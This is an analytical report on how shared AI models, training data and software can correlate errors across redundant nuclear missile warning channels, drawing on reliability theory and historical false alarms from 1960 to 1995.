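# Correlated errors from shared AI models and training data in nuclear missile warning

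## How does missile warning use redundancy, and what does it assume?

Missile warning means detecting and assessing a missile attack while the missiles are in flight. The United States, Russia and China operate infrared satellites and large radars to do this. Warning is part of a larger system that the Pentagon calls nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, which also carries a president's orders to the forces. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command Control and Communications NC3 Operations* (2026) likens NC3 to a nervous system.

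A warning system can produce a false alarm, which is a report of an attack or launch that is not happening, or a missed attack, which is a real attack that goes unreported. To guard against both, nuclear-armed states use more than one channel. A channel is a path from a sensor to an assessment of attack, including the software and the people who read its output. When one channel reports missiles, officers look to another for confirmation.

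Redundancy protects a country only if the confirming channels do not make the same mistake for the same reason. Two programs that interpret different sensors may share training data, a vendor or a base model (a large pretrained model that developers adapt for several applications). Their errors could then coincide, and a second report of attack would look like confirmation while adding very little evidence. Governments publish little about the software in their warning systems, so most of the evidence on this risk comes from other fields. The warning chain itself is better documented, especially for the United States.

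### From launch to assessment

US Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) traced the American warning sequence step by step in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. *HQ Space Delta 4* (Space Operations Command, 2022), a later Space Force directive, describes much the same sequence with newer equipment.

Satellites are the first to detect a ballistic missile. Their infrared sensors can pick up the hot plume from its motor in the opening minutes of flight. The data travel through relay stations to a ground station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. According to Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Force unit there ensures that warning data are analysed, characterised and validated before they go out. Software does much of the early processing, joining successive detections into a track, the apparent path of a missile. Sometimes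 it joins detections of something else into a false track, which looks like a missile's path when there is no missile.

Radars detect a missile later than satellites do, because the missile has to rise into their field of view. A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echo from a solid object, so it doesn't need to detect an exhaust plume. The Space Force counts seven ground radars, including sites in Alaska, Massachusetts and Greenland, and six of the seven warn of attack. Hart and Goldwater say that an intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes and that the northern radars pick it up several minutes after the satellites. Waiting for a second sensor uses up some of that time, and a submarine can fire from much closer, which leaves even less.

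The reports then go to Missile Warning Centers and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Staff there correlate the reports, working out whether a plume and a radar echo belong to the same event. NORAD's commander judges whether North America is under attack, and the assessment goes to the president, the secretary of defense and the Canadian government.

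People take part in each of these steps. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the current systems as semi-automated, with human operators still interpreting the data and assessing the threat. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts a Cold War routine in which NORAD's command director contacted sensor sites around the world while the Pentagon opened a conference call.

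Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference: a missile display conference for duty officers, a threat assessment conference that brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference that included the president. Few cases went beyond the first level. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. No comparable recent figures are public.

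### Detection, discrimination and notification

The most detailed public text on the procedures is Strategic Instruction 534-16, which US Strategic Command, responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a security research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under freedom of information law. In July 2026, the institute's director reviewed the 111-page document in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). Hayes cautions that Strategic Command may have replaced the instruction since, and may have modernised the equipment and many of the procedures, but thinks the main architecture still holds.

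Strategic Command divides warning into three roles:

- **Detection** is the identification of a "mission event", such as a missile launch or a nuclear detonation, against background noise and the known population of satellites. Its examples of noise are aurora, solar glare and interference.
- **Discrimination** is the analysis that separates events threatening US interests from events that do not, using features such as direction and location.
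- **Notification** is the transmission of those results to command centres, by computer link or by voice.

Taken literally, these definitions leave it almost entirely to the detection stage to determine whether anything happened. Discrimination starts with a mission event and sorts it by where it is heading. A false track that passed detection would therefore enter discrimination as a launch, and it would be classified as a threat if it pointed at North America. Operators may well question the track at that stage, but the definition of discrimination doesn't require them to check again whether the launch was real, so that check falls to confirmation by another sensor.

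Strategic Command also accepts that errors will get through. It writes that each role involves an adjustable trade-off between how well the system performs and how often it produces anomalous reports, and that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Making the system less sensitive reduces false alarms from sources such as glare, but raises the risk of missing fainter launches, and therefore an attack. Hayes finds this hard to reconcile with the instruction's constant demand for "unambiguous" information, and says that designing procedures around such a notion is likely misleading, if not delusional.

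### Strategic and theatre warning

How much ambiguity the military tolerates depends on who receives the warning. Strategic warning concerns nuclear attack on the United States and its allies, and goes to national leaders. Theatre warning goes to commanders in a region such as the Middle East or Korea, whose troops may have only minutes to take cover from a shorter-range missile. For theatre warning, Strategic Command follows a policy it confusingly calls "assured" warning, which gives priority to the fastest possible report, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

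Theatre warning therefore reports first and checks afterwards. A theatre unit that detects a launch opens a voice conference and reports at once. The Missile Warning Center hears the report at the same time as the troops, then works out whether the data are real. If they are false, the unit sends a cancellation. This order makes sense because a needless trip to the shelter does little harm. A false strategic warning could do vastly more harm, so the checks must come before the assessment reaches the president.

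The theatre network is formally separate from the strategic one, but the same infrared satellites and the same ground station supply both. Hayes concludes that a data-quality problem or a cyber fault there could affect both networks at once. Because much of the data is the same, the stricter standard for strategic warning lies in what people do with it.

### Dual phenomenology

The main safeguard in strategic missile warning is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two types of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like a missile plume to an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a missile-like radar echo. A spent rocket stage falling out of orbit can look like a missile on radar, but it has no burning motor. Few natural events are likely to resemble a missile to both types of sensor, in the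 right places and in the right order.

It is unclear from the public record how binding the practice is. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" that helps officers to evaluate ambiguous data, so they treated it as a property of the equipment and a useful cross-check. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, went further and wrote that signals of an attack on the United States must meet dual phenomenology criteria before anyone assesses them as a viable threat. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, go further still and describe a requirement that two sources confirm an incoming missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike.

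Requiring two kinds of sensor for an attack assessment is a much weaker condition than requiring them for a launch, and the Pentagon study supports the weaker one. It also describes the president as the sole launch authority, and none of these texts shows that the practice binds the president. An article in War on the Rocks ties the option of launching under attack to "medium or high confidence" in the sensor data, a level that might not require two kinds of sensor.

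The official wording is also inconsistent. On 1 December 2022, in its directive on Delta 4, the unit that runs the warning sensors, Space Operations Command wrote that neither satellite outputs nor radar data can "by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Four days later, its directive on the warning squadrons repeated the sentence for satellites but left out radars. The omission may be an editing slip, or it could mean that radar data alone is sometimes enough. The public text does not show which.

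Missile warning also loses redundancy when only one kind of sensor can observe an attack. According to the Mitchell Institute's *Space Based Early Warning* (2022), American ground radars cannot track China's and Russia's new low-flying hypersonic missiles in time to give warning. Chambers and colleagues add that a conventional war might damage or destroy some warning sensors before any nuclear decision arises. Officers must then either do without confirmation from a sensor that works on a different physical principle or wait for evidence that may never come. The published documents give no general rule for choosing between the two.

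Even in peacetime, the two kinds of sensor may not both cover the whole threat area. Strategic Command defines "warning coverage" as the system's ability to detect launches with both kinds of sensor, but it rates the infrared and radar systems separately. A system is rated green if it covers at least 75 percent of a defined threat area. Two systems that each cover exactly 75 percent of the same area might overlap in only half of it. This example is not evidence of how much the real sensors overlap, but it shows that two green ratings alone do not establish that both systems could detect a launch from anywhere in the area.

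### Why two satellites are not two kinds of physics

Strategic Command also uses "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. For theatre warning, an area rates green only if all of it has stereo coverage. Two lines of sight fix the plume's position in three dimensions, and a glint that reaches one satellite may miss the other. Arms Control Wonk (2008) says that a natural phenomenon is less likely to resemble a launch as the number of points on the apparent trajectory grows, but advises against relying much on this. It says the better protection is that the United States can usually view a launch from two or more satellites.

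Both satellites still measure heat. An intense fire on the ground is hot from every angle, so if its signature resembled a missile plume, it could mislead both. The satellites also send their data to the same ground station. Stereo coverage removes errors that depend on a satellite's position, but it is much less effective against errors from infrared sensing or the software that processes the data.

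### Redundancy and independence

Redundancy is the use of more than one channel for the same task, so that the whole system still works if one channel fails. If a kitchen has two identical smoke detectors and the battery in one runs flat, the other can still detect a fire. But if someone burns toast, both detectors go off, and the second alarm gives the cook no new information. This is a common-mode failure, in which two or more channels fail through one shared cause (engineers also call it a common-cause failure).

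The detectors were not independent. Two channels are independent if, given what is really happening, an error in one makes an error in the other no more or less likely. The definition has to account for what is really happening because both detectors should sound in a real fire, and that agreement doesn't mean their errors are related.

A warning system can have sensors that rely on different physics, independent processing of their data, or independent judgement of their alerts, and it can have any one of these without the others. For example, replacing one of two smoke detectors with a heat detector would keep toast from setting off both. But the cook could still be misled if both devices fed one control panel whose program mistook an ordinary test signal for a fire, or if the cook had just heard of a fire next door and took any beep as proof.

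Physical independence is the best documented of these in the American system, since satellites and radars measure different things. The record on independent processing is more mixed. According to Hart and Goldwater, in 1980 data from satellites and from the coastal radars that watched for submarine missiles went directly to four command posts. Three of these also received NORAD's own analysis, so duty officers there could compare two computations. Data from the other radars went only to NORAD, so for that data everyone else relied on NORAD's computation alone.

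More recent documents describe redundancy without independent processing. According to Space Operations Command, the backup for the Buckley ground station has the same hardware and software suites as the main site. It would keep missile warning running through a fire or power cut at Buckley, but it can be expected to repeat a software error if it receives the same data. Communications are also duplicated. Under the 2011 instruction, sensors send the same message over a fast link and a slower, more robust one, and a computer at the correlation centre deletes the second copy. The extra link makes delivery more likely, and the deletion prevents one report from being counted as two.

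In peacetime, theatre operators must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Hayes stresses that this is not a two-person rule. It catches an accidental press, but an operator who believes a false track is real will press the button again. In a crisis the site commander may drop this requirement. For strategic warning, Chambers and colleagues list human analysts and a conference among the checks on false alarms, and note that analysts consider the international situation when they judge whether a warning is accurate. This should help them dismiss a stray signal in calm times, but in a crisis the same news reaches all of them and seems likely to make each readier to believe in an attack. That is an inference about how people reason, and the study reports no test of it.

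The usual definition of dual phenomenology blurs these distinctions. The Pentagon handbook that Chambers and colleagues quote asks for "two independent information sources using different physical principles", but different physical principles secure only part of that independence. Richter and Tom come close to the missing part when they describe two physically distinct systems with independent assessment chains, a separation that fusing the sensors' data can erode. A radar and an infrared satellite could meet the handbook's requirement for different physical principles even if their software had been trained on the same simulated launches and the analysts for both used the same AI tool to interpret the results. It is unclear how much confidence their agreement would then justify, or how anyone could determine this before relying on it.

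## How much protection is lost when errors are correlated?

The value of a second report of attack depends on how often the second channel errs when the first has erred. If the channels err independently, that rate is the second channel's ordinary error rate. If their errors are correlated, it can be far higher, even when each channel is very accurate on its own.

### The joint error formula

The joint error rate of two channels is the share of cases in which both are wrong at once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of the mathematics of redundant software, write it as the product of the two error rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the errors tend to fall on the same cases. Written with a correlation instead, the formula is:

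P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρσ₁σ₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The pairwise error correlation, ρ, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide. The standard deviations of the errors are σ₁ = √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and σ₂ = √(p₂(1 − p₂)), because each error either happens or doesn't.

Suppose each channel errs once in 1,000 cases. If the channels are independent, they err together once in a million cases. At a correlation of 0.1, they err together about once in 10,000 cases, or a hundred times as often. Even a correlation of 0.001 doubles the rate at which they err together, compared with independent channels.

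The effect on confirmation is just as large. Suppose the first channel has reported an attack and the second hardly ever misses a real one. If their errors are independent, the second channel would also report an attack in only one of every 1,000 false alarms, so its report multiplies the odds of a real attack by about 1,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1, it would do so in about one of every 10, and its report multiplies the odds by only about 10. An officer who assumed the errors were independent would therefore overestimate the odds of an attack by a factor of about 100.

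These error rates are illustrative, since no government publishes the real ones. A low correlation can also be misleading when the two channels differ in accuracy. If one errs once in 1,000 cases and the other once in 10, their correlation can be at most about 0.095, which it reaches when the less accurate channel is wrong every time the more accurate one is.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants often use a simpler description, the beta-factor model. They assume that a fixed share, beta, of each component's failures comes from a common cause that disables the whole group at once, and that the rest are independent. With a failure rate of one in 1,000 and a beta of 0.1, the common cause disables both channels once in 10,000 cases, and independent failures coincide less than once in a million. For channels with equal and low error rates, beta is therefore nearly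 equal to the correlation.

In this model, adding channels may not help if their errors are correlated. Three independent channels with this error rate would all fail in one case in a billion. With a beta of 0.1, all channels would fail in about one case in 10,000, however many the designers add.

In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on digital reactor controls, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that this all-or-nothing assumption suits software. A program does exactly what its code specifies, so an input that triggers a defect in one copy will trigger it in every copy. They add that using different suppliers does not guarantee protection, citing a 1990 case in which several mathematics programs from different companies, written in different languages, produced the same wrong results.

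Engineers estimate beta from records of past failures. *Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bui, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes these records as sparse, open to dispute over how to classify an event, and slow to reflect new equipment. In its example, a pair of emergency diesel generators, the industry value is 0.0138. This is an alpha factor, which is closely related to beta and gives the share of failure events in which both generators fail. The paper used a historical database with only 52 generator failures.

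Bui and colleagues tried to supplement the records by simulating one cause of failure, metal fatigue in an oil coupling. The simulation gave a much lower value for that cause, about 0.0023, and most of the uncertainty came from imperfect repairs rather than the physics of the metal. But the coupling accounted for only one of the 52 failures, so the overall value fell only from 0.0138 to 0.0136.

Missile-warning software has no comparable public record, and a newly trained model would have no operating history. Any beta would therefore be a judgement, and the result is very sensitive to it. If two channels each err once in 1,000 cases, a beta of only 0.01 would make them fail together about 11 times as often as if they were independent.

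### Why separately built channels fail together

The beta-factor model describes how often failures coincide but doesn't explain why two separately built programs would fail on the same input. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in the NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained that this can happen without any contact between the developers because some inputs are hard for everyone.

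They imagined a large population of programmers, all writing software to the same specification. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of the resulting programs that would fail on it. Later writers call this the difficulty of the input. Two programs picked at random from this population are independent on any given input, so both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that occur in use, the result is:

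P(both wrong) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term is the figure for independent errors, where p is the average error rate. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is never negative. Separately built programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They illustrated this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another 60 percent. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails in 26 percent of tosses instead of 25, although neither coin affects the other.

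The effect is much larger when errors are rare. Suppose that one scene in 1,000 is hard, and that each warning channel errs on half of the hard scenes and 0.05 percent of the rest. Suppose also that the channels err independently within each group. Each channel's overall error rate is then almost exactly one in 1,000. Both channels err on a quarter of the hard scenes, so those scenes alone produce a joint error rate of one in 4,000. This is about 250 times the one in a million expected if the channels' errors were independent overall. Hard scenes cause 99.9 percent of the joint errors, although they cause only half of each channel's errors.

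Eckhardt and Lee also calculated the effect on majority voting, using an assumed spread of difficulty because they had no measurements. In their example, five programs voting together failed about 100 times less often than a single program. Assuming independence would have predicted an improvement of more than 100,000 times. A designer would have needed 17 programs rather than five to get the failure rate below one in a billion.

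### When different cases are hard for different channels

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same inputs are hard for every program. A satellite and a radar observe the same event in very different ways, so their software may find different events hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods, A and B, each with its own difficulty for every input:

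P(both wrong) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the scenes that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the two will err together less often than independent channels would.

The possible gain from doing better than independence is small when errors are rare. If each channel in the earlier example has its own one-in-1,000 set of hard scenes, with no overlap, the joint error rate falls to about three quarters of what it would be if errors were independent. If one in 100 of each channel's hard scenes is hard for both, the joint rate rises to more than three times the independent rate. A designer who wants to do better than independence therefore has to keep the overlap extremely small.

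Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They still thought it reasonable to expect some benefit from using different methods, because two methods are unlikely to make exactly the same inputs hard. But if the second method produces much less accurate programs, a pair with one program from each method can fail together more often than two programs built by the better method.

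Their review also applies to dual phenomenology. Engineers recommend measuring different physical quantities because the sensors and transmission are then less likely to share physical failures. Littlewood and colleagues warn that this reasoning doesn't extend to design faults in the processing, where a claim of low correlation needs separate evidence. For example, one sensor would correctly detect the hot plume of a space rocket on an unfamiliar path and the other would correctly detect its solid body, but both programs could still mistake the rocket for an attack.

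Both models give averages over all the programs developers might have written. A country operates one particular set of channels, which may share many more or far fewer hard scenes than average. Experiments with separately written programs have found wide variation of this kind.

### Why the decision rule matters

The effect of correlated errors depends on how officers combine the two channels' reports. Under a "both" rule, they accept an attack as real only if both channels report it. A false alarm then requires both channels to be wrong at once, which happens more often when their errors are correlated. An attack is missed if either channel fails to report it. Correlation makes the two channels more likely to miss the same attacks, so fewer attacks are missed in total.

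Under an "either" rule, one report is enough to trigger a warning, so the effects are reversed. Correlated misses make it more likely that an attack goes undetected, while correlated false alarms reduce the total number of false alarms. The table assumes that each channel raises a false alarm in one of 1,000 quiet cases and misses one of 1,000 attacks.

| Rule | Error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.1 |
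|---|---|---|---|
| Both must report | False alarms per million quiet cases | 1 | 101 |
| Both must report | Missed attacks per million attacks | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Either is enough | False alarms per million quiet cases | 1,999 | 1,899 |
| Either is enough | Missed attacks per million attacks | 1 | 101 |

Under the "both" rule, correlation adds 100 false alarms per million quiet cases and removes 100 misses per million attacks. A warning system faces quiet cases every day and may never face an attack, so correlation would add more false alarms than it removes misses. Misses and false alarms can also be correlated to different degrees. If the software in both channels discards unfamiliar tracks, the channels' misses will be correlated, but their false alarms may not be.

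Eckhardt and Lee showed that if more than half of all programs would fail on some input, adding voters makes a majority vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

Much of the theory comes from protection systems that use the "either" rule. The standard example in Littlewood and colleagues is a plant with two safety channels, either of which can order a shutdown. An unnecessary shutdown is usually tolerable, so the designers worry about both channels missing a real emergency. In nuclear warning, an unnecessary response could start a war, so the "both" rule is the natural choice and the concern is that both channels will raise a false alarm together.

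The rule may also change with the political situation. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, draw on nuclear analyst Bruce Blair's account of the Cold War system. In his account, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about how likely an attack was at the time. Positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence could already supply one of the two, so a positive indication from a single type of sensor would be enough. NORAD was also prepared to count an unexplained sensor outage in a crisis as a sign of attack.

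If this account is right, a crisis turned a "both" rule for the sensors into something close to an "either" rule. In the table, that change raises false alarms from 1 to 1,999 per million even if the sensors are independent, a far greater loss of protection than a correlation of 0.1 causes.

### Published estimates of accidental war

Several analysts have tried to estimate how likely false alarms are to start a nuclear war, and their results depend heavily on the rule for deciding whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues use "launch on warning" for a policy under which leaders may respond to a warning from one type of sensor, and "launch under attack" for a policy that requires warnings from both types.

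In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Marsh (1985) found accidental war "not very probable" with launch under attack but significantly more likely with launch on warning. Her analysis of launch under attack involves overlapping time intervals and an expected waiting time, which suggests that she treated a coincidence as two separate alarms overlapping by chance. That approach would leave out a single fault that sets off both alarms.

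In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD's data that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack had about a 50 percent chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. Barrett and colleagues describe this as an estimate of serious alarms that stay unresolved during a crisis. If one unresolved alarm is enough to trigger an attack, the figure is little help in estimating how often two channels would be wrong together.

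The data are also open to dispute. Marsh criticised an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference called to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, although NORAD did not define false alarms that way. She pointed out that the conferences could have become more frequent because of more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling them.

Following several earlier models, Barrett and colleagues explicitly assumed that false indications of attack are independent random events that arrive at a constant average rate. One false alarm therefore doesn't make another more likely, so the assumption would not fit a fault that caused a burst of them. Barrett and colleagues also treated the model's variables as uncorrelated except where they specified a dependence, such as leaders being more willing to launch in a crisis.

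However, they estimated the frequency of coincident false alarms from American records for 1977 to 1983, rather than by multiplying the error rates of satellites and radars. In their model, a threat assessment conference means that a second type of sensor has backed up the first. The yearly figures add up to six threat assessment conferences and 999 lower-level display conferences, or about one threat assessment conference for every 170 display conferences. This count already includes the effects of any common causes at work in those years, which makes the estimate more robust than one based on multiplication, although the totals alone cannot show how many of the six had a common cause.

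Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of an inadvertent US-Russian nuclear war at 2 percent on average, with a median of 0.9 percent and a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The average fell to 1 percent when they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times. They advise giving more weight to the ranges than to any single value, and some inputs are little more than placeholders. They had no historical cases for estimating the chance that leaders would launch in a crisis after the most serious kind of false alarm, so they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

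Using historical counts assumes that the rate of coincident alarms has stayed roughly the same since 1983. New software shared between channels could raise that rate, and the old records would not show the increase. Barrett and colleagues tested false-alarm rates from zero up to the historical level, but none higher.

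## Has one fault ever misled several warning channels?

A single fault has misled several warning channels at least twice in the United States. In November 1979 and June 1980, a fault in NORAD's computer system made a false attack appear at several command posts. Officers recognised the alarms as false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Three other well-known false alarms, in 1960, 1983 and 1995, each began with a single type of sensor.

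| False alarm | What failed | What it misled | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, October 1960 | Processing that did not exclude echoes from the Moon | One radar site and the NORAD display it fed | The computer predicted no impact points |
| Exercise data, November 1979 | The separation of test data from live data | Displays at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon | Satellites and radars showed no attack |
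| Faulty chip, June 1980 | The device that formatted NORAD's outgoing messages | Displays at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, but not at NORAD | Sensors showed no attack, and the displays disagreed |
| Soviet satellites, September 1983 | Infrared detection, probably because of sunlight on clouds | The satellite channel | The duty officer's judgement, and later the silence of the radars |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | The delivery of advance notice to radar crews | The radar channel and the leaders it alerted | The rocket's path led away from Russia |

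### The Moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, days after it began operating, the warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising Moon. The echoes set off a level five alarm, then the highest, at NORAD, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history. The radar scanned two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. The Moon entered the lower beam and took 20 minutes to reach the upper one, about half the flight time planners expected of a Soviet missile. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points.

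*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same explanation. Neither history includes the claim in Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) that the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty.

No other type of sensor could have checked the radar, because the first operational infrared warning satellite was more than ten years away. The staff instead noticed an inconsistency within a single channel. Engineers then stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but orbiting satellites and their fragments began to set off alarms in both beams, at Thule and at a second site in Alaska. The two sites used the same model of search radar. Ray does not record whether they ever raised an alarm over the same object, but a second site prone to the same mistake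 would have been a poor check on the first.

A decision from the same autumn became important 20 years later. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, was about to get its own warning display. According to Wainstein and colleagues, Air Force headquarters rejected plans to send the radar's data directly to the command and had NORAD pass it on instead.

### Exercise data in the live system

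On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, the same information appeared simultaneously at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

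The attack was a simulation. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live display. The Archive calls the popular story, that an officer loaded a war-games tape into the wrong machine, a distortion. UPI (2019) repeats that story.

An Air Force review board investigated the case for four months but did not establish how this happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that the board could not reproduce the failure and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

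Officers found the error by going back to the sensors. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, within minutes they had reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar sites, and neither showed an attack. The false data had entered the system between the sensors and the displays. All the command posts were showing data from the same source, so their agreement was no evidence of a real attack.

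### The chip that wrote 2s

The June 1980 fault was even further from the sensors. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled these messages. As Hart and Goldwater explain, a faulty chip in it replaced some zeros with 2s, at random and differently for each command post.

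The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes what officers saw. On 28 May, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. On 3 June it showed two missiles, then 200, and, six minutes after that day's first false display, 2,020 from the northern radars. The Pentagon's display stayed clear for 12 minutes, then showed 200 missiles, and soon 220 that had supposedly already landed. Bomber crews started their engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the day's first false display.

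Engineers installed a program to catch the error if it recurred. On 6 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, and false attack warnings appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the Pentagon's alternate command centre within seconds of one another. The new program did not stop them, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route, so the fault did not affect it. NORAD's staff therefore could not see the false data that their equipment was sending to everyone else. When Strategic Air Command phoned on 3 June to ask about the missiles, NORAD replied that it had no sign of any.

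Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the crews disbelieved their displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The last two reasons depended on the fault producing nonsense. In 1979, by contrast, the false data came from a simulated attack and several posts received the same data, so the sensors were probably the only reliable evidence against that alarm.

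Strategic Air Command could check some types of false report better than others. It could compare a report of submarine-launched missiles with data it received directly from satellites and coastal radars. But it still received the northern radars' data only through NORAD, under a 1960 decision by Air Force headquarters, so its only direct evidence about the 2,020 missiles those radars had supposedly detected came from the satellites.

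One of these alarms nearly reached the president. William Odom, a White House military assistant, phoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at about 3 a.m. and eventually reported 2,200 Soviet missiles. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since the first false display on 3 June appeared at 2:26 a.m. and a chip writing 2s over zeros could produce a count of 2,200.

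### Changes after the alarms

In 1981 the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the failures and the repairs. Its report, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, attributes the failures to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages. After the 1979 alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility, so that nobody would need to test software on the live system.

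After June 1980, NORAD changed its line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. New programs compared each outgoing message with its input data, and a new display showed NORAD's staff what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Strategic Air Command changed that rule so that, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors.

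As a stopgap, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which bypassed the faulty multiplexer. Brown's memorandum adds that all the command centres would receive the same information in this mode. That would prevent the confusion of 3 June, but it would also remove one of the clues that had exposed the error, because a false report from the backup computer would look the same everywhere.

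GAO considered the failures of 1979 and June 1980 preventable, but expected sensors to keep producing false indications of launches because no system can allow for every exception. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from 1985, notes that false events continued even though NORAD had worked on their causes.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms

Much less is public about the other two cases, because neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published inquiries like the American ones. UPI recounts that in September 1983, Soviet satellites reported the launch of several American Minuteman missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, received multiple warnings. In the standard account, which relies heavily on interviews he gave years later, sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the infrared sensors. The system reported five missiles in all,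 but a single cause could have produced all five reports, so they were not independent evidence of an attack.

Petrov reported a false alarm before the ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and that he did not fully trust the new satellites. The radars, which were an independent channel, then detected nothing, but this evidence came too late to inform his decision.

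In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to the radar crew like a submarine-launched missile. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crew. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Analysts still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

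In 1995 the radar correctly detected a real rocket, so dual phenomenology, which checks a warning against a second type of sensor, could have reinforced the mistake. The missing evidence was Norway's notice of the launch, which did not come from a sensor.

In a similar American case, on 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. According to Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, but the missiles were not aimed at North America.

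### What the conference counts show

Marsh obtained yearly counts of warning conferences from NORAD:

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
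| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

GAO is probably mistaken in listing a third threat assessment conference for 1980, on 6 June. Hart and Goldwater do not list it, and a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says officers kept the alarm from escalating to such a conference.

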